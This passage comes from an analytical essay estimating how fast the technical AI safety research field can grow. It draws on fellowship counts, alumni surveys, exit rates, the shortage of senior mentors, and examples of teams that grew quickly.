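The hiring review also cites MATS's figure that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Suppose that 80% of 2,000 fellows took full-time technical posts, and that 10% of the existing 600 researchers left during the year:

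600 − 60 + (0.8 × 2,000) = 2,140

The field would grow by 257% in one year. At the growth rates of 22 to 41% that fit the published counts, it would have only about 730 to 850 people. **To grow at those rates with 10% leaving, the field needs only 190 to 310 new researchers a year, or 10 to 15% of 2,000 fellows.**

An undercount of existing researchers can't explain the gap on its own. If the field had 1,200 people, the same calculation would give 2,680, still 123% growth. Adding 1,600 newcomers would produce growth of 41% or less only if the field already had more than 3,100 technical researchers.

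McAleese made his count in September 2025, so a real acceleration in 2026 wouldn't appear in it. But most of the gap probably comes from treating every completed fellowship as a possible new employee.

### Where do the fellows go?

Some people do more than one fellowship. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. Together they had therefore done at least 786 fellowships, or 1.2 each. The true number is probably higher, since people may leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

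Others take non-technical jobs. About a third of the people in Clay's sample attended GovAI, Talos, Tarbell or IAPS, which mostly prepare people for policy or journalism. The hiring review seems to count governance fellows separately, but its author cautions that "research" sometimes includes legal and policy research.

The 80% also includes people without jobs at safety organisations. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. If 29% of all 446 MATS alumni worked independently, that would be about 130 people, but McAleese's 2025 list includes only two individuals. Fewer than half of the alumni replied to the survey, and if the rest were half as likely to do such work, the overall share would be 57% rather than the 78% found among respondents. Clay also estimated about 80% for all nine fellowships,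 but he judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and calls the result directional.

The table combines these adjustments.

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Fellowships completed in 2026 | 2,000 |
| Different people, at 1.2 fellowships each | 1,650 |
| In technical work, if a third are not | 1,100 |
| Employed or interning, at MATS's 49% | 540 |

With 540 new researchers and 60 leavers, the field would still grow by 80%. For growth to stay within 22 to 41%, only 17 to 28% of the 1,100 technical fellows could take new posts. That is plausible if most programmes, especially short or remote ones, place fewer people than MATS does. Some fellows already work in the field or belong to a university group on McAleese's list, so adding them would count them twice. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says some of its participants have done AI safety research before.

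Even MATS has had cohorts in which few participants were hired immediately. MATS reports that 61% of the participants who continued their research after its early 2024 programme worked full-time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, while 33% did independent research, 22% were doing doctorates and 17% had found no job by December 2024. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly hired more than 40% of the first cohort of its own fellowship.

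There may also be few junior posts. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations. About four of them (6%) were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and excludes large AI companies and unadvertised jobs.

### How many people leave?

The 10% exit rate is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how many established researchers leave each year. Alumni surveys give partial evidence. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent in 72 worked on making AI more capable. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his sample (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

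In the MATS survey, 22% of respondents did neither paid nor independent alignment work. If all of them had joined the field and then left over about a year and a half, the exit rate would be 15% a year. The true rate among respondents is probably lower, because some never joined and others were still studying. But people who left may have been less likely to answer.

The exact rate at which researchers leave hardly affects the calculation for 2026. With 2,000 fellows and 80% conversion, the field would reach 2,170 researchers if 5% left and 2,080 if 20% did. The rate matters more over several years. A field that grows 30% a year must recruit 35% of its current size each year if 5% leave, and 50% if 20% do.

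### The shortage of mentors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It concluded that even organisations with money can't absorb more junior researchers, because they lack senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality falls. MATS raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it describes the results as impressions from interviews. But the 2026 hiring review also reported that research managers were particularly hard to recruit. In the 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), organisations with 10 to 30 staff listed strong managers and communicators among their priorities.

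Hiring becomes very selective because training the wrong person wastes time that supervisors can't spare. According to MATS, organisations look for people who can work independently from the start, and they trust recommendations from colleagues they know more than interviews or publications. This makes entry hard even for experienced outsiders. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

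AI tools may make junior posts scarcer. Some people MATS interviewed said senior engineers get more out of coding tools because they notice bad code, whereas juniors often accept it. Organisations expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they stop training juniors, they will have fewer senior researchers later. Computer science had a similar problem in the late 1970s, when companies hired people who might otherwise have become professors.

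Fast growth itself makes mentors scarce. If a field grows by 30% a year even after losing 10% of its people annually, about two thirds of its researchers joined within the last three years. If people need three years of experience before they can supervise, only a third of the field can. With growth of 10% a year and the same losses, more than half could. The contagion model leaves this out because it treats all active researchers as equally good at recruiting.

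MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows would need nearly 1,700 mentor places. Even if every mentor took part three times a year, filling those places would take about 560 people, almost the whole technical field in McAleese's count. Other programmes must give each mentor more fellows, use mentors from outside the field or provide less supervision.

### Teams that doubled or tripled

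Some teams have grown much faster than one would expect given the mentor shortage. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grantmaking team tripled in a year, while Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten. Both teams are small, and Longview needed only six hires. The UK AI Security Institute also grew from one frontier AI researcher to 23 in eight months.

*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, while leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. That growth estimate may be a little high, since OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.8-fold a year by one commenter's figures. Headcount rules can also limit growth. Some larger organisations told MATS that they had enough supervisors but that these rules stopped them from hiring.

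These cases show that supervision limits growth more in some places than in others. But an organisation can double in size by hiring experienced people from other safety organisations, which adds nobody to the field. AI companies can also recruit from a very large pool of software engineers, many of whom don't need training in safety research.

A shortage of people willing to mentor may not be the main limit on growth. At MATS, applications from mentors have grown 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers it deploys has grown only 1.25-fold. Many of the would-be mentors may lack experience, or MATS may lack the money and staff to run larger cohorts. It is now expanding by running three fellowships a year.
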